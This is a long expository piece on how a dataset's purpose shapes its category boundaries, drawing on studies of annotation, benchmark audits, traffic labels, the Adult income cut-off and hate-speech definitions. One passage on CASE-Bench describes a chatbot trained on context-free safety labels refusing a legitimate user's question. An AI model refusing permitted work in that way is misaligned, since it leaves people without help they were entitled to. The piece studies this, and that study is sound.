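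Researchers have found some evidence that this happens. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) cites work from 2021 that found a trade-off between collapse and performance when a network trained on broad classes has to learn the finer classes within them. It also cites a 2025 method that makes the last layer collapse, controls how far the earlier layers collapse, and still transfers well to new tasks. But those results come from the standard test, in which a network trained on a large dataset is adapted to smaller ones. They don't show whether the network can separate classes that its training labels had merged, and *Neural Collapse by Design* doesn't test this in its own experiments either. A developer who hopes to recover a merged class will therefore have to test the particular network.

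It is safer to train on detailed labels from the start, and this need not make the model worse at the broader task. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) explains why with a short calculation. The probability that a model gives to "tiger" is the probability it gives to "feline" multiplied by the probability of "tiger" given that the animal is a feline. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the penalty splits into two parts:

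L_fine = L_coarse + L_intra-class

L_coarse is the penalty for getting the broad class wrong, and L_intra-class is the penalty for confusing finer classes within it. A model trained on the fine labels therefore also learns the broad task. The paper argues that this can even improve its broad predictions, provided the boundaries that suit the two tasks are mostly the same.

A model trained on the four kinds of animal in the table could serve both purposes. Adding its probabilities for house cats and wild cats gives the probability of a feline, and adding those for house cats and tame non-felines gives the probability that the animal is safe to cuddle. But detailed labels help only if they separate the items that the new purpose separates. Dividing felines by colour, for example, would create more classes but still group tigers with ginger cats.

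### When a higher score reflects an easier task

More detailed classes usually mean lower scores, so a developer who chooses labels by their scores will tend to choose broad ones. The Mars terrain project, for example, scored 74% with 14 classes and 92% with 5. Högberg and colleagues present these figures as the accuracy of two separately trained models. The project's own summary, *NOAH-H, a deep-learning, terrain classification system for HiRISE* (2020), reports them as results from the final run of one model, before and after grouping the classes, and measures mean intersection over union instead of accuracy. For each class, this measure divides the number of pixels that both the model and the annotators put in the class by the number that either of them did. The results are then averaged over the classes.

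According to the summary, grouping helped so much because many of the surface types shade into one another, and the model mostly confused classes within the same group. After grouping, these mix-ups no longer counted as errors. Merging a model's classes can never lower its plain accuracy, because every correct answer stays correct. If the team had merged all 14 classes into a single "ground" class, the model would have been 100% accurate but useless.

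The team therefore can't use the score to decide which classes to use. They wanted to find hazards for a rover, so they separated large sand ripples from small ones by whether a rover could probably cross them. The 5 groups keep that distinction but combine smooth and rugged bedrock. A geologist who only wants to know where bedrock is exposed may not mind. Someone planning a route might prefer the 14 classes despite their lower score, and could still merge some later.

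The 92% also applies only to the project's own labels. *Does machine learning mean the end of geological mapping?* (Wright, 2023) compares the model's output for another site, Jezero crater, with a map that the science team for NASA's Perseverance rover drew. On the same measure, the 5 groups scored 65% for large ripples, 50% for loose ground, 45% for bedrock, 6% for boulder fields and 3% for small ripples. Some of this drop may be due to distribution shift, since the landforms at Jezero differ slightly from those in the training data (Wright, Barrett and colleagues, 2022, *Jezero crater, Mars*). But the two sets of classes also didn't match. The closest class to "boulder fields" on the geologists' map was talus, the broken rock that collects below slopes. Wright also stresses that the model only describes textures, while geologists interpret how the rocks formed and in what order.

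Kelly found a similar effect in banking. Kelly's standard definition of a bad current account, adapted from a bank's own, combined four cut-offs, including being more than £500 over the agreed limit. Kelly varied the cut-offs within ranges that an expert considered sensible, which gave 5,880 definitions, and trained a model for each. Kelly scored each model by its Gini coefficient, which is 0 for ranking accounts no better than chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. The model for the standard definition scored 0.409, and the best alternative scored 0.65.

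Kelly considers having the bank adopt whichever definition is easiest to predict. That would be reasonable if the bank had no preference among the 5,880 definitions, but scores tended to be higher when fewer accounts counted as bad. One alternative scored 0.612 and labelled 7.5% of accounts bad, compared with 12.3% under the standard definition. All of its cut-offs were at least as strict as the standard ones, so a bank that switched to it would improve its score partly by no longer looking for about two fifths of the accounts it used to consider bad.

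## Do people label the same items differently when the question changes?

Several research teams have come close to measuring a boundary disagreement rate by giving annotators the same pictures or posts but different questions, instructions or background information.

### Judging features and judging violations

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested a shortcut for building systems that enforce rules. A developer who wants to detect breaches of a dress code could ask annotators whether each outfit includes a short skirt, then have a program apply the rule. The annotators' answers would be descriptive labels, which record whether an item has a feature. The developer could instead ask whether each outfit breaks the dress code, which would produce normative labels. If the rule depends only on the features, the two methods should give the same answer.

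The team wrote four imaginary codes, each with three features. An item with any one of the features breaks the code.

| Setting | Features that break the code | Extra violations when annotators judged only features |
|---|---|---|
| Dress code | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15–20 points |
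| Dogs in apartments | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15–20 points |
| Online comments | Negative about race, religion or a similar characteristic; threatening; obscene | Under 8 points |

Each setting had 2,000 pictures or comments, and 20 people labelled each item in each condition, for a total of 40,000 judgments per condition. The team recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through Mechanical Turk, and nobody could work on two conditions of the same setting. The descriptive group answered yes or no for each of three features and never saw the code. The researchers counted a yes to any feature as a violation. The normative group read the code, decided whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified the decision.

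The descriptive labels produced more violations in all four settings. The team also averaged the size of the gap for each item, ignoring its direction, and got about 10 points for clothing and comments and 20 for meals and dogs. Some of that is due to chance. If an item divides people evenly, two groups of 20 answering the same question will differ by about 12 points on average. But chance would not make all four settings differ in the same direction, so the figures in the table are better evidence than these averages.

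The difference was statistically significant for 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of individual meals, including 63% of the meals that had divided the descriptive group. These figures don't measure how often the majority label changed. If the share of people who see a violation falls from 95% to 75%, the majority label stays the same, but a fall from 60% to 40% reverses it. The researchers also chose items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary collection.

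### Why the normative group found fewer violations

The way the researchers combined the features could have inflated the descriptive figures. Suppose people judging a harmless item carelessly say yes to each feature 10% of the time, independently. With three features, 27% of them will say yes at least once, and the program will record a violation for each of them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the descriptive group also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often than the normative group did.

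That comparison is weakened by the possibility that people who have just judged that a dog doesn't violate the code may be reluctant to call it large. The team therefore asked some participants about the features before asking for a verdict, and found no significant difference in the verdicts. Asking whether an item complied with the code, instead of whether it violated it, also made no significant difference.

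Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the descriptive labels differed from the normative ones because the descriptive group didn't know what the labels were for. "High skin exposure", for example, may mean one thing at an office and another at a party. A third group judged only the features but knew the setting. Its instructions for the dog pictures mentioned dogs that "would not be out of place in small indoor spaces". This group's labels still differed from the normative labels in all four settings, and for meals and dogs they did not differ significantly from those of the group without context. So a developer who explains the intended use to annotators, but still asks them only about features, may get much the same labels as before.

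Balagopalan and colleagues suggest leniency as the explanation. Someone who wrongly calls a dog large has only misdescribed it, but someone who wrongly finds a violation might cause a neighbour to lose their pet. If a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation, the certainty needed to find a violation rises from 50% to two thirds, so an annotator who is 60% sure that a dog counts as large will find no violation. The study didn't test this explanation directly. If it is right, leniency is one way that a purpose moves a boundary, because the use of a label determines how much harm a mistake does.

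Unlike in the tiger example, the two groups in this experiment had the same properties to consider, but their labels still differed. Balagopalan and colleagues consider the normative labels arguably the correct ones for a system that judges violations. A nutritionist who wants to count sugary school meals might prefer the descriptive ones.

### What the models learned

The team trained image and text models on either descriptive or normative labels, then tested them on new items with normative labels. In all four settings, the models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and more often reported violations where people had found none. On average, accuracy fell by as much as it would have if the team had corrupted 20–40% of the training labels or discarded 50–95% of the data.

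For the comments, switching from descriptive to normative labels raised a small model's accuracy by 5.5%, while using a larger model with the descriptive labels raised accuracy by only 2.1%. This comparison is rough because the models' scores varied a good deal between training runs.

### When the question stays the same

Labels can also shift for reasons that have little to do with purpose. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators to five layouts of one task. Everyone read the same definitions and judged tweets from the same set of 3,000 for hate speech and offensive language. Annotators marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech when both questions were on one screen and they ticked whatever applied, but 33.5% when they judged all their tweets for hate speech first and for offensive language afterwards.

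That difference of almost 7 points is about as large as the gap Balagopalan and colleagues found for clothing and comments. Their two groups also used slightly different forms, since the normative group had an extra question. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the gaps of 15–20 points for meals and dogs are stronger evidence that the question itself mattered. Models that Kern and colleagues trained on one layout also did no better on test labels from that layout than on labels from the others, which suggests that the models did not learn clearly different boundaries from the different layouts.

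What annotators have just been thinking about can also affect their labels. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, asked 104 people how harmful they found invented posts about immigration, religion or gender. Sixty of them first read a short story about a local dispute and discussed with a chatbot how its themes related to their own lives. This group labelled 17.3% of the posts "clearly harmful", compared with 9.5% in the group that went straight to labelling.

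Munir and colleagues wrote the posts so that a reader's background would probably change the interpretation, and they regard the effect as an upper bound. They acknowledge that the preparation may have hinted at the answer they wanted, but point out that agreement fell in the prepared group, whereas a hint should have raised it. This makes a hint less likely but doesn't rule it out, because some people may have taken it and others not.

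### Birds, lipstick and canoes

Rewording a question can also change how people label ordinary objects. In the picture contest that Parrish and colleagues ran, the first group of annotators judged whether a label such as "bird" applied to a picture. The second group saw a model's answer and judged whether the model was right. The two questions are logically equivalent, but of the 8,326 picture-label pairs that both groups judged, 35.8% received a different result ("yes", "no" or "ambiguous") from each group.

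Nearly all of these changes were into or out of "ambiguous", and only 15 pairs went from a clear yes to a clear no or the reverse. In one of these pairs, 68% of the first group saw lipstick in a picture, but 71% of the second group agreed with a model's answer that there was none. In another, 16% of the first group saw a canoe, but 71% of the second group agreed with a model's answer that there was one. Some annotators may have deferred to the model, although in other examples they moved away from its answer.

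The change in wording alone can't explain the 35.8%. No one was in both groups, the second group included no Canadians, and only the second group read definitions of typical model errors. A label needed 66% of the votes to count as clear, so a single vote could move a pair into or out of "ambiguous". Parrish and colleagues did not ask the second group the original question, which would have shown how many pairs change category when only the voters change. The pairs were also unusually difficult, because the team rechecked only those where people had disagreed with one another or with a model.

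### Adding context

Other experiments keep the question the same and give annotators more information. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, had workers label 8,018 tweets twice, once with the preceding conversation and about three months later without it. Three workers from the same pool labelled each tweet in each round. They labelled 10% of the tweets abusive with the conversation and 18% without it. In one tweet, the writer swears and announces that they are hanging up. It looks aggressive by itself, but the conversation shows that it is a joke about someone else's phone call. Swearing correlated more strongly with the abusive label when workers saw only the tweet (0.77) than when they also saw the conversation (0.39).

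Context sometimes matters less. *Toxicity Detection* (2020) found that showing annotators the previous comment changed the perceived toxicity of only 5.2% of comments. In a larger follow-up, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), the toxicity score most often stayed the same when annotators saw the context, and when it changed, it usually fell.

In these studies, the extra text helped annotators understand what the writer meant. A worker who mistakes a joking tweet for a threat will probably change the label after seeing the conversation, even if the purpose and the category boundary stay the same. The results are a good reason to show annotators the conversation, but they are weak evidence that a system's purpose changes category boundaries.

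Context is more closely tied to purpose when annotators judge what a chatbot may safely answer, because the risk depends on what the user will do with the answer. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested how context affects these judgments, using questions that look harmful. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's summary of the released data, also titled *CASE-Bench*, the study paired each of 450 questions with one safe and one unsafe context, and about 21 people judged each pair. The contexts describe the situation, including who is asking and why. For example, *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the safe contexts, describes someone taking a marketing course who asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media.

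Sun and colleagues report that context substantially affected people's judgments, and that the probability of chance producing so large a difference was below 0.0001. This is good evidence that the effect exists, but the probability doesn't measure its size. The researchers wrote the contexts to make each question safe or unsafe, so the experiment can't show how often real users' circumstances would change a label. Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect for health and financial advice in *Safe for Whom?*, but they used a language model as the judge.

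An annotator who sees only the question has to imagine who is asking. If most annotators imagine a criminal, the question will be labeled unsafe, and a chatbot trained on the dataset may refuse to help the marketing student. A company that runs a homework app for children and one that trains fraud investigators would need different labels for the impersonation question, even if they agreed about what the words meant.

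### Inviting opinions or imposing a rule

Annotation guidelines can let each annotator decide where a category's boundary lies or try to set one boundary for everyone. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that dataset makers should choose between these approaches based on how the dataset will be used. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs annotators' own opinions, while a social media company needs labels that follow its content policy, even if annotators disagree with it. Röttger and colleagues say that most makers of language datasets have followed neither approach, so their labels don't represent a range of opinions or consistently apply one rule.

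They call the first approach "descriptive" and the second "prescriptive". This differs from the distinction between descriptive and normative labels. Balagopalan and colleagues would count both approaches as descriptive, since in both cases annotators judge whether a post is hateful, not whether it breaks a platform's rules.

Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had them all label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt a tweet was hateful. The second said whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely.

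| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition did no better than asking for opinions, and the two groups tended to disagree about the same posts. The annotators given the definition apparently fell back on their own views. A class name with a one-line description may therefore leave the boundary largely to the annotators, even if the developer believes the description settles it.

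The detailed guidelines made people agree much more, but the agreement figures don't show which labels they agreed on. Another company could write equally detailed guidelines for a stricter policy, and its annotators might agree just as well on different labels. Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in writing the rule down, because outsiders can then read it and object to it. They also accept that no guidelines cover every case. Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages when a whistleblower shared them in 2021.

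Balagopalan and colleagues left words such as "large" and "short" undefined. Guidelines that defined a large dog as one over 60 centimetres at the shoulder would give a lenient annotator less discretion, so the gap between descriptive and normative labels would probably shrink. But whoever chose that threshold would have had to weigh a neighbour's wish to keep a pet against other residents' comfort, as the normative group may have done for each picture. The purpose would therefore still affect the labels through the guidelines.

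None of these experiments varied the purpose for professional annotators with detailed guidelines, so the size of the effect among them is unknown. Some indirect evidence suggests that experts label more consistently. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), a study in which people labelled social influence techniques in texts, experts' initial agreement with one another was 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.29 for non-experts. When they labelled the same texts again later, the experts' agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.51, and the non-experts' 0.39. Even the experts were far from consistent, although some of the changes may reflect what they learned as they worked.

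A company that employs moderators could measure the effect directly. It could give them all the same written policy and the same posts, then ask half to record which prohibited features each post contains and the other half to decide whether to remove the post.

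## What happens when datasets are reused or combined?

A developer who can't afford new labels usually looks for an existing dataset that seems close enough. Researchers who want to compare algorithms do the same, and a dataset that enough of them use becomes a benchmark, a shared test on which they report scores.

### Which pig is it?

Researchers recorded pigs' airway pressure before and during induced bleeding to find out whether the pressure could reveal a haemorrhage before it became critical. The recordings are now in the UCR Time Series Classification Archive, the standard benchmark for algorithms that classify sequences of measurements. The archive labels each recording with the pig it came from, and the algorithm has to identify which of the 52 pigs that was.

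An algorithm can get a perfect score on this task by learning the quirks of each animal's breathing and ignoring the bleeding. The new labels also work against the old purpose, because they put recordings of the same pig when healthy and when bleeding in the same class. In the tiger example, house cats got the same label under both purposes. Here, knowing which pig was recorded doesn't help you predict whether it was bleeding, provided that each pig was recorded equally in both states.

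In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) traced all 128 of the archive's datasets to their sources and concluded that 52 do not pose a real prediction problem. They describe four ways this happened.

| How the label arose | Datasets | Example | What the source was for | What the archive asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a detail of the recording | 13 | Italian electricity demand | Utility records, with no classes | Is it October–March or April–September? |
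| From the identity of whoever or whatever produced it | 14 | Heart signals from four people | Finding the place and extent of a heart attack's damage | Which person is it? |
| By replacing the task | 13 | Movements of a Wii game controller | Identifying the user | Which of ten gestures is it? |
| From a toy task | 17 | Two actors' hand movements | Testing similarity-search methods | Is the actor drawing a gun or pointing? |

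Five datasets each belong in two rows, so the counts add up to 57. For one of these, the archive's curators filmed actors drawing a gun or pointing, then labelled the recordings by the actor's sex. They filmed only one man and one woman, so an algorithm that recognises those two people will appear to have learned to tell men from women.

Only some of the 52 datasets show one purpose replacing another. According to the audit's descriptions, at least nine come from studies meant to identify a different class from the same recordings. Many others come from records that nobody had collected for classification. The toy datasets never had an outside purpose. In one, a program hides one of two shapes in random noise, which guarantees that methods designed to look for such shapes will succeed.

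Some of the new questions are also more useful than the count suggests. Recognising gestures from a game controller has obvious applications, even though the people who made the recordings wanted to identify users. It is harder to think of a use for predicting from pedestrian counts whether it is the weekend. Swelam and colleagues accept that a derived label doesn't by itself make a task invalid. They judge a task by whether somebody outside the original paper needed the prediction and whether the archive kept that task.

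They still consider the archive a reasonable instrument for comparing algorithms. All the algorithms face the same labels, so a researcher can learn which reproduces them best, and the pig labels accurately record which pig was which. But the ranking is not a reliable guide to which algorithm to use in a hospital, because an algorithm can come first by picking up recording artefacts or the subject's identity, which a nurse watching for haemorrhage does not need.

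A change of purpose can also change how the data must be split for a fair test. Three of the archive's datasets use electrical signals from the muscles of five people performing six kinds of grasp. One is labelled by grasp, as in the source study, another by person, and the third by the person's sex. To test whether an algorithm can recognise a grasp by someone new, a researcher must keep each person's recordings on one side of the split between training and test data. To test whether it can recognise a person, the researcher needs recordings of the same people on both sides, taken in separate sessions. The archive's splits meet neither requirement, since all five people appear on both sides of the grasp split and each person was recorded in a single session.

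Swelam and colleagues found that in 41 of the 128 datasets, the test data were not independent of the training data because the two shared sources or contained exact copies. This overlap inflates scores even when the labels are exactly what a user wants, so it needs a separate check.

### One connection, several possible labels

Network operators and security teams often want to know what encrypted traffic is for, even though they can't read it. They can train a model on flows, where a flow is the series of packets exchanged over one connection. In *SoK*, Huang and Yang (2026) audited 13 public datasets of encrypted traffic and followed them from collection to later use.

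They distinguish four ways in which later researchers reuse the labels:

- Direct reuse keeps the released labels and classes.
- Remapping reorganises the classes but keeps the same target.
- Task redefinition uses the traffic to identify something else.
- Multi-source combination pools several datasets and fits their labels into one scheme.

None of these adds evidence about where a flow came from. If the original researchers recorded only which program they were running, a later team can't tell from the labels which program opened each connection.

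Datasets commonly contain labels that are correct for one question but wrong for another. To collect examples of Skype traffic, for instance, researchers may run Skype, record everything the computer sends and receives, and label it all "Skype". Some of those flows will come from Windows running in the background. For these, the label correctly describes what the researchers were doing when they made the recording, but not which program produced the flow. Huang and Yang call this coarse inheritance.

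They measured its effects with MIRAGE, a dataset of traffic from Android apps in which system logs link individual flows to the app responsible. They took 84,990 of these flows from 47 apps and replaced each label with the most common app among the other flows in the same recording. They then trained models on either the original or the altered labels and tested them all against the original labels. The flows were the same throughout, so any difference between the models had to come from the labels.

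The replacement changed only 4.54% of the labels, but it removed 23 of the 47 apps from the training labels. The accuracy of a logistic regression model rose from 25.4% to 30.4%, while its balanced accuracy, which weights each app equally regardless of traffic, fell from 25.6% to 15.1%. A small neural network showed the same pattern. The 23 missing apps account for just 0.58% of the flows, so a model that never recognises them loses very little plain accuracy. A low boundary disagreement rate can therefore hide the complete loss of a class, which would matter to someone looking for a rare app.

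The second problem Huang and Yang describe is overstrict filtering. When a browser opens a connection, it usually states the name of the server it is contacting, which makes a convenient label. A team that wants to identify website visits might keep only the flows whose server name matches the website. But a page also fetches images, scripts and other material from servers with different names, and this filter would discard those flows.

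To see how much such a rule leaves out, they recorded visits to 61 websites and used the browser's own logs to trace 36,143 flows to the visits that caused them. Only 13.58% of the flows had a matching server name. A model trained on the matching flows had a balanced accuracy of 82.05% on test flows selected by the same rule, but 39.18% on all the test flows. A model trained on all kinds of flows scored 77.99% on the matching test flows and 72.66% on all of them. Someone choosing between the two models by their scores on the matching flows would have picked the one that is worse at recognising website visits.

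In this experiment, accuracy fell from 82% to 39% because of a rule that treats "belongs to this visit" and "has this server name" as the same thing. The fall looks like a distribution shift because the labels stayed the same while the mix of test flows changed. A team that only wants to identify connections by server name can use the rule without harm.

How a dataset should be cleaned also depends on its purpose. Computers on a local network often exchange short messages to look up one another's names, and these are almost useless for identifying which app is running. In a widely used dataset called ISCXVPN, a published set of rules for filtering out such background traffic removes 81.82% of the flows. Huang and Yang calculated the best balanced accuracy any model could reach on the first 20 packets of each flow, given that some flows look identical but have different labels. Filtering raised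 this maximum from 62.37% to 84.38%. The filter is sensible for identifying apps but could be a mistake for detecting intruders, because attackers can exploit the same name-lookup messages and the filtered dataset would contain no examples.

### What counts as a high income

Adult, the census dataset mentioned earlier, is a rare case in which researchers have been able to change a category boundary while keeping everything else the same. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) contains 48,842 records that Barry Becker extracted from 1994 US census data. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data used in fairness research, Adult's makers wanted a resource for benchmarking learning algorithms on socially relevant data, so the task did not come from a need to know who earned more than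 $50,000.

Researchers later began using the dataset for a different purpose, testing methods for making models treat groups fairly, because it records sex and race. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) counted more than 300 papers on fairness that had used it. The $50,000 cut-off matters much more for this work, because incomes differ between the groups. In 1994 the median US income was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women.

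A model that answered "no" for everyone would therefore be right about 76% of the time overall, but about 88% of the time for Black people and 89% for women. Ding and colleagues report that a standard model trained on Adult is 85% accurate overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women. Higher accuracy for disadvantaged groups is unusual, and most of the model's apparent success with these two comes from where the cut-off lies. Compared with always answering "no", the model gains about nine points for the population as a whole and less than four for either group.

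Adult records only whether a person earns more than $50,000. To try other cut-offs, the team had to find the census survey it came from and match Adult's columns by hand against more than 400 candidate variables. Their reconstruction has 49,531 rows and includes each person's actual income. They raised the cut-off in steps from $6,000 to $70,000, trained a new model at each step, and measured how far each model fell short of two fairness criteria. Demographic parity requires the model to predict a high income for the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires it to correctly identify the same share of each group's actual high earners.

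Accuracy, the size of the fairness violations, and the performance of three well-known methods for making models fairer all varied substantially with the income cut-off. Achieving either demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy significantly more near $25,000 than near $50,000. When one of the methods was used to enforce demographic parity, the violation of equal opportunity grew steadily as the cut-off rose. At high cut-offs, so few people counted as high earners that comparing the methods on equal opportunity was difficult.

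The people and their recorded characteristics were the same at every step, so these differences come from the boundary alone. When Kelly moved cut-offs in credit data, the old model often remained usable. Fairness results are more sensitive to the cut-off because they measure a gap between groups, and a cut-off that most of one group can't reach changes that gap directly. A paper that used Adult to show that its method achieves fairness with little loss of accuracy may have shown this only for the $50,000 cut-off.

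Ding and colleagues built a replacement for Adult from newer census data. They kept the $50,000 cut-off so that researchers could substitute the new dataset for Adult, but they also supply versions with other cut-offs. In the 2018 version, always predicting the more common label is correct 63.1% of the time, so about 37% of people are above the cut-off, compared with about 24% in Adult. The same cut-off picks out a broader group partly because a dollar was worth less by 2018.

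Two datasets can also use the same label for different quantities. *Census-Income (KDD)*, a larger relative of Adult in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, has the same $50K cut-off but applies it to a person's total income instead of adjusted gross income. Its documentation warns that the label may therefore behave differently from Adult's. A researcher who pooled the two would have to notice this warning to learn of the difference, because the labels in both are only "over $50K" or "under $50K".

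Some researchers have changed their practice. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025), a study of how anonymising data affects fairness, uses the reconstructed incomes, sets the cut-off at the median and then varies it. But *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) reports that fairness studies still commonly rely on a few old benchmarks, including Adult, and lists contrived prediction tasks as one of those benchmarks' known faults.

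### A class name that fails inspection and one that passes

A simpler way to check a dataset is to read some of it. Cech, Wegen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Standardness Clouds Meaning* that researchers tend to skip this step once a dataset has become standard. They looked at 15 papers that used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of nearly 20,000 messages from online discussion groups, and found that none examined whether the dataset suited the paper's purpose. Two of the 15 papers that used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, did. The sample consisted of papers that ranked highly on Google Scholar, so it gives only a rough indication of researchers' habits.

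Each message in 20 Newsgroups has the name of its discussion group as its label. Cech and colleagues read the first 100 messages labelled "alt.atheism" and judged that only 26 were about atheism. Among the rest, one was part of an argument about whether sex before marriage causes depression, and another listed introductory articles for newcomers to read before posting.

All 100 messages appeared in the group, so none of these labels is a mistake. A program that suggests where to post a message could learn from them quite well, because people in a group wander off the subject. The labels fail when a researcher treats them as a record of what each message is about. A model that then scores highly may have learned who writes in the group, or which arguments were going on at the time. This is more likely because about 3% of the authors wrote 27% of all the posts in the collection.

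The figure of 26 also depends on what Cech and colleagues counted as being about atheism. They judged each message without its surrounding conversation, and by what a reader in 2015 or later would understand by atheism. They decided that a guide to an atheist discussion group is not about atheism, though a librarian might disagree. The 100 messages were also the first in file order, so neighbouring ones may come from the same conversation, and the share in the rest of the class could be quite different.

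They then looked at 100 MNIST images labelled "0", and every one was recognisably a zero. The digits came from forms on which people had been asked to write numbers, so the labels were hardly open to dispute. Developers of systems that read postcodes, cheques or exam marks will all want the same label for these images. The boundary would matter only to someone whose documents mix digits with letters, where a round shape might also be a capital O. A developer can reuse the labels for a class like this with little worry about purpose, although the images might be too clean or old-fashioned to represent the handwriting in a new application.

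### Five words for abuse

Labels for abusive language are harder to reuse because researchers don't agree on the names of the classes or their boundaries. They have built datasets for "hateful", "toxic", "offensive", "abusive" and "uncivil" language. Some papers treat two of these words as synonyms, while others treat one as a special case of the other. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner compared the public datasets in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (2020) to see what their classes had in common. According to Bhandari's summary in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023), they concluded that dataset makers use different definitions for similar concepts, which makes many of the datasets incompatible.

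The label schemes that Bhandari reviews show how this happens. Founta and colleagues sorted tweets into abusive, hateful, normal and spam. Vidgen and colleagues divided abuse into three classes, by whether it targets an identity, an affiliation or a person. They also used three classes of acceptable language, including slurs that aren't hateful in context and "counter speech", which objects to abuse. Cercas Curry and colleagues rated messages from −3, for the most abusive, to 1. A team merging these datasets would have to decide which of Founta's categories fits an angry reply to a racist, and which of Cercas Curry's ratings count as abuse.

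For Perspective, a tool that many websites have used to screen comments, Google defines a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people likely to leave a discussion. That definition suits a newspaper that wants to keep its readers talking, but it is a poor guide to hate speech. Swearing about a football result might drive people away, while a politely worded claim that some ethnic group is inferior might drive nobody away.

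Perspective also keeps information that a majority vote would discard. Bhandari explains that if 3 out of 10 annotators call a comment toxic, Google trains the model to score it 0.3 instead of labelling it "not toxic". Forums for children and for political debate can then use different cut-offs, but whatever cut-off they choose, the score doesn't measure hatred towards a group or the severity of an insult.

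Bhandari also describes a modular scheme by Khurana and colleagues for writing such definitions. It has five parts: which groups count as targets, their social status, who the speaker is, the type of negative remark, and what might follow from it. Two datasets whose definitions differ on these parts will label some posts differently, even if both are called "hate speech". For example, a dataset that covers only minorities will have attacks on a dominant group labeled "not hateful". If somebody combines it with a dataset that covers every group, similar posts will have opposite labels, and the merged file will not include the reason.

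### Testing a classifier on someone else's posts

Researchers often measure how well labels transfer by training a classifier on one dataset and testing it on another. Since 2018, several teams, including Fortuna's in 2021, have done this for hate speech and found that classifiers generalise poorly. A classifier's score on its own dataset therefore tends to be higher than its score elsewhere.

These experiments change both the labelling rules and the text being labelled. One dataset might contain tweets about an election and another comments from a far-right forum, so the topics and slang differ too. A classifier could fail because it has never seen a particular slur, even if both teams of annotators would have labelled it the same way. Some of its mistakes will come from the difference between the rules, but we can't tell how many from the total.

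*Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2023) suggests that definitions aren't the only thing that affects how well datasets work when reused or combined. It found that some datasets are much better than others as training data for use elsewhere, and that combining datasets produced more robust classifiers than the best single one. This held even when the combined set was no larger than the individual ones, so the benefit didn't come only from having more examples. If the datasets' rules had contradicted each other on most posts, mixing them should have made the classifier worse. The datasets probably agree on a large core of plainly hateful posts, and the wider variety of language probably helps more than the conflicts over borderline posts hurt.

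That is encouraging for someone who wants to catch the obvious cases. It is less reassuring for a company whose policy differs from the datasets on slurs between friends or attacks against a majority, because those posts may be too few to affect an average.

A cleaner experiment would have trained annotators label one set of posts under each dataset's guidelines. The share of labels that changed would show how often the datasets' category boundaries disagree on those posts. Researchers can do something similar more cheaply by giving a language model different definitions of toxicity. Human annotators might not reproduce the original boundary even with the original instructions, because many datasets have only a short definition. A definition like that made little difference in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues.

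### Merging pictures

Image datasets allow a better comparison, because a team can merge the same pictures with and without reconciling their labels. Cityscapes, a set of street scenes for research on driving, has separate classes for a person on foot and a rider. COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, labels both "person". A driving system has to distinguish the two because cyclists move faster than pedestrians, but someone searching a photo album for people doesn't. If a developer pools the datasets without reconciling their labels, a model will be rewarded for labelling a cyclist from Cityscapes "rider" and penalised for giving a cyclist from COCO the same label.

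In 2020, Lambert and colleagues published MSeg, a combined dataset for models that assign a class to every pixel. They found that models trained on a naive merge of the source datasets performed poorly because the class lists and annotation habits were inconsistent. They drew up a single list of classes and had annotators relabel more than 220,000 objects in over 80,000 images, which took 1.34 years of combined work. A model trained on the reconciled labels was substantially more robust on datasets it had never seen than one trained on the naive merge. Both mixtures drew on the same source datasets, so the improvement is good evidence that conflicting labels had done harm.

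At the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, Liao and colleagues presented a way to automate part of this work for object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it. Their method learns how annotators labelled the target dataset, then adjusts the boxes and class labels of other datasets to match. Across four scenarios and seven datasets, detectors trained on the adjusted labels scored an average of 1.88 points higher on the standard measure.

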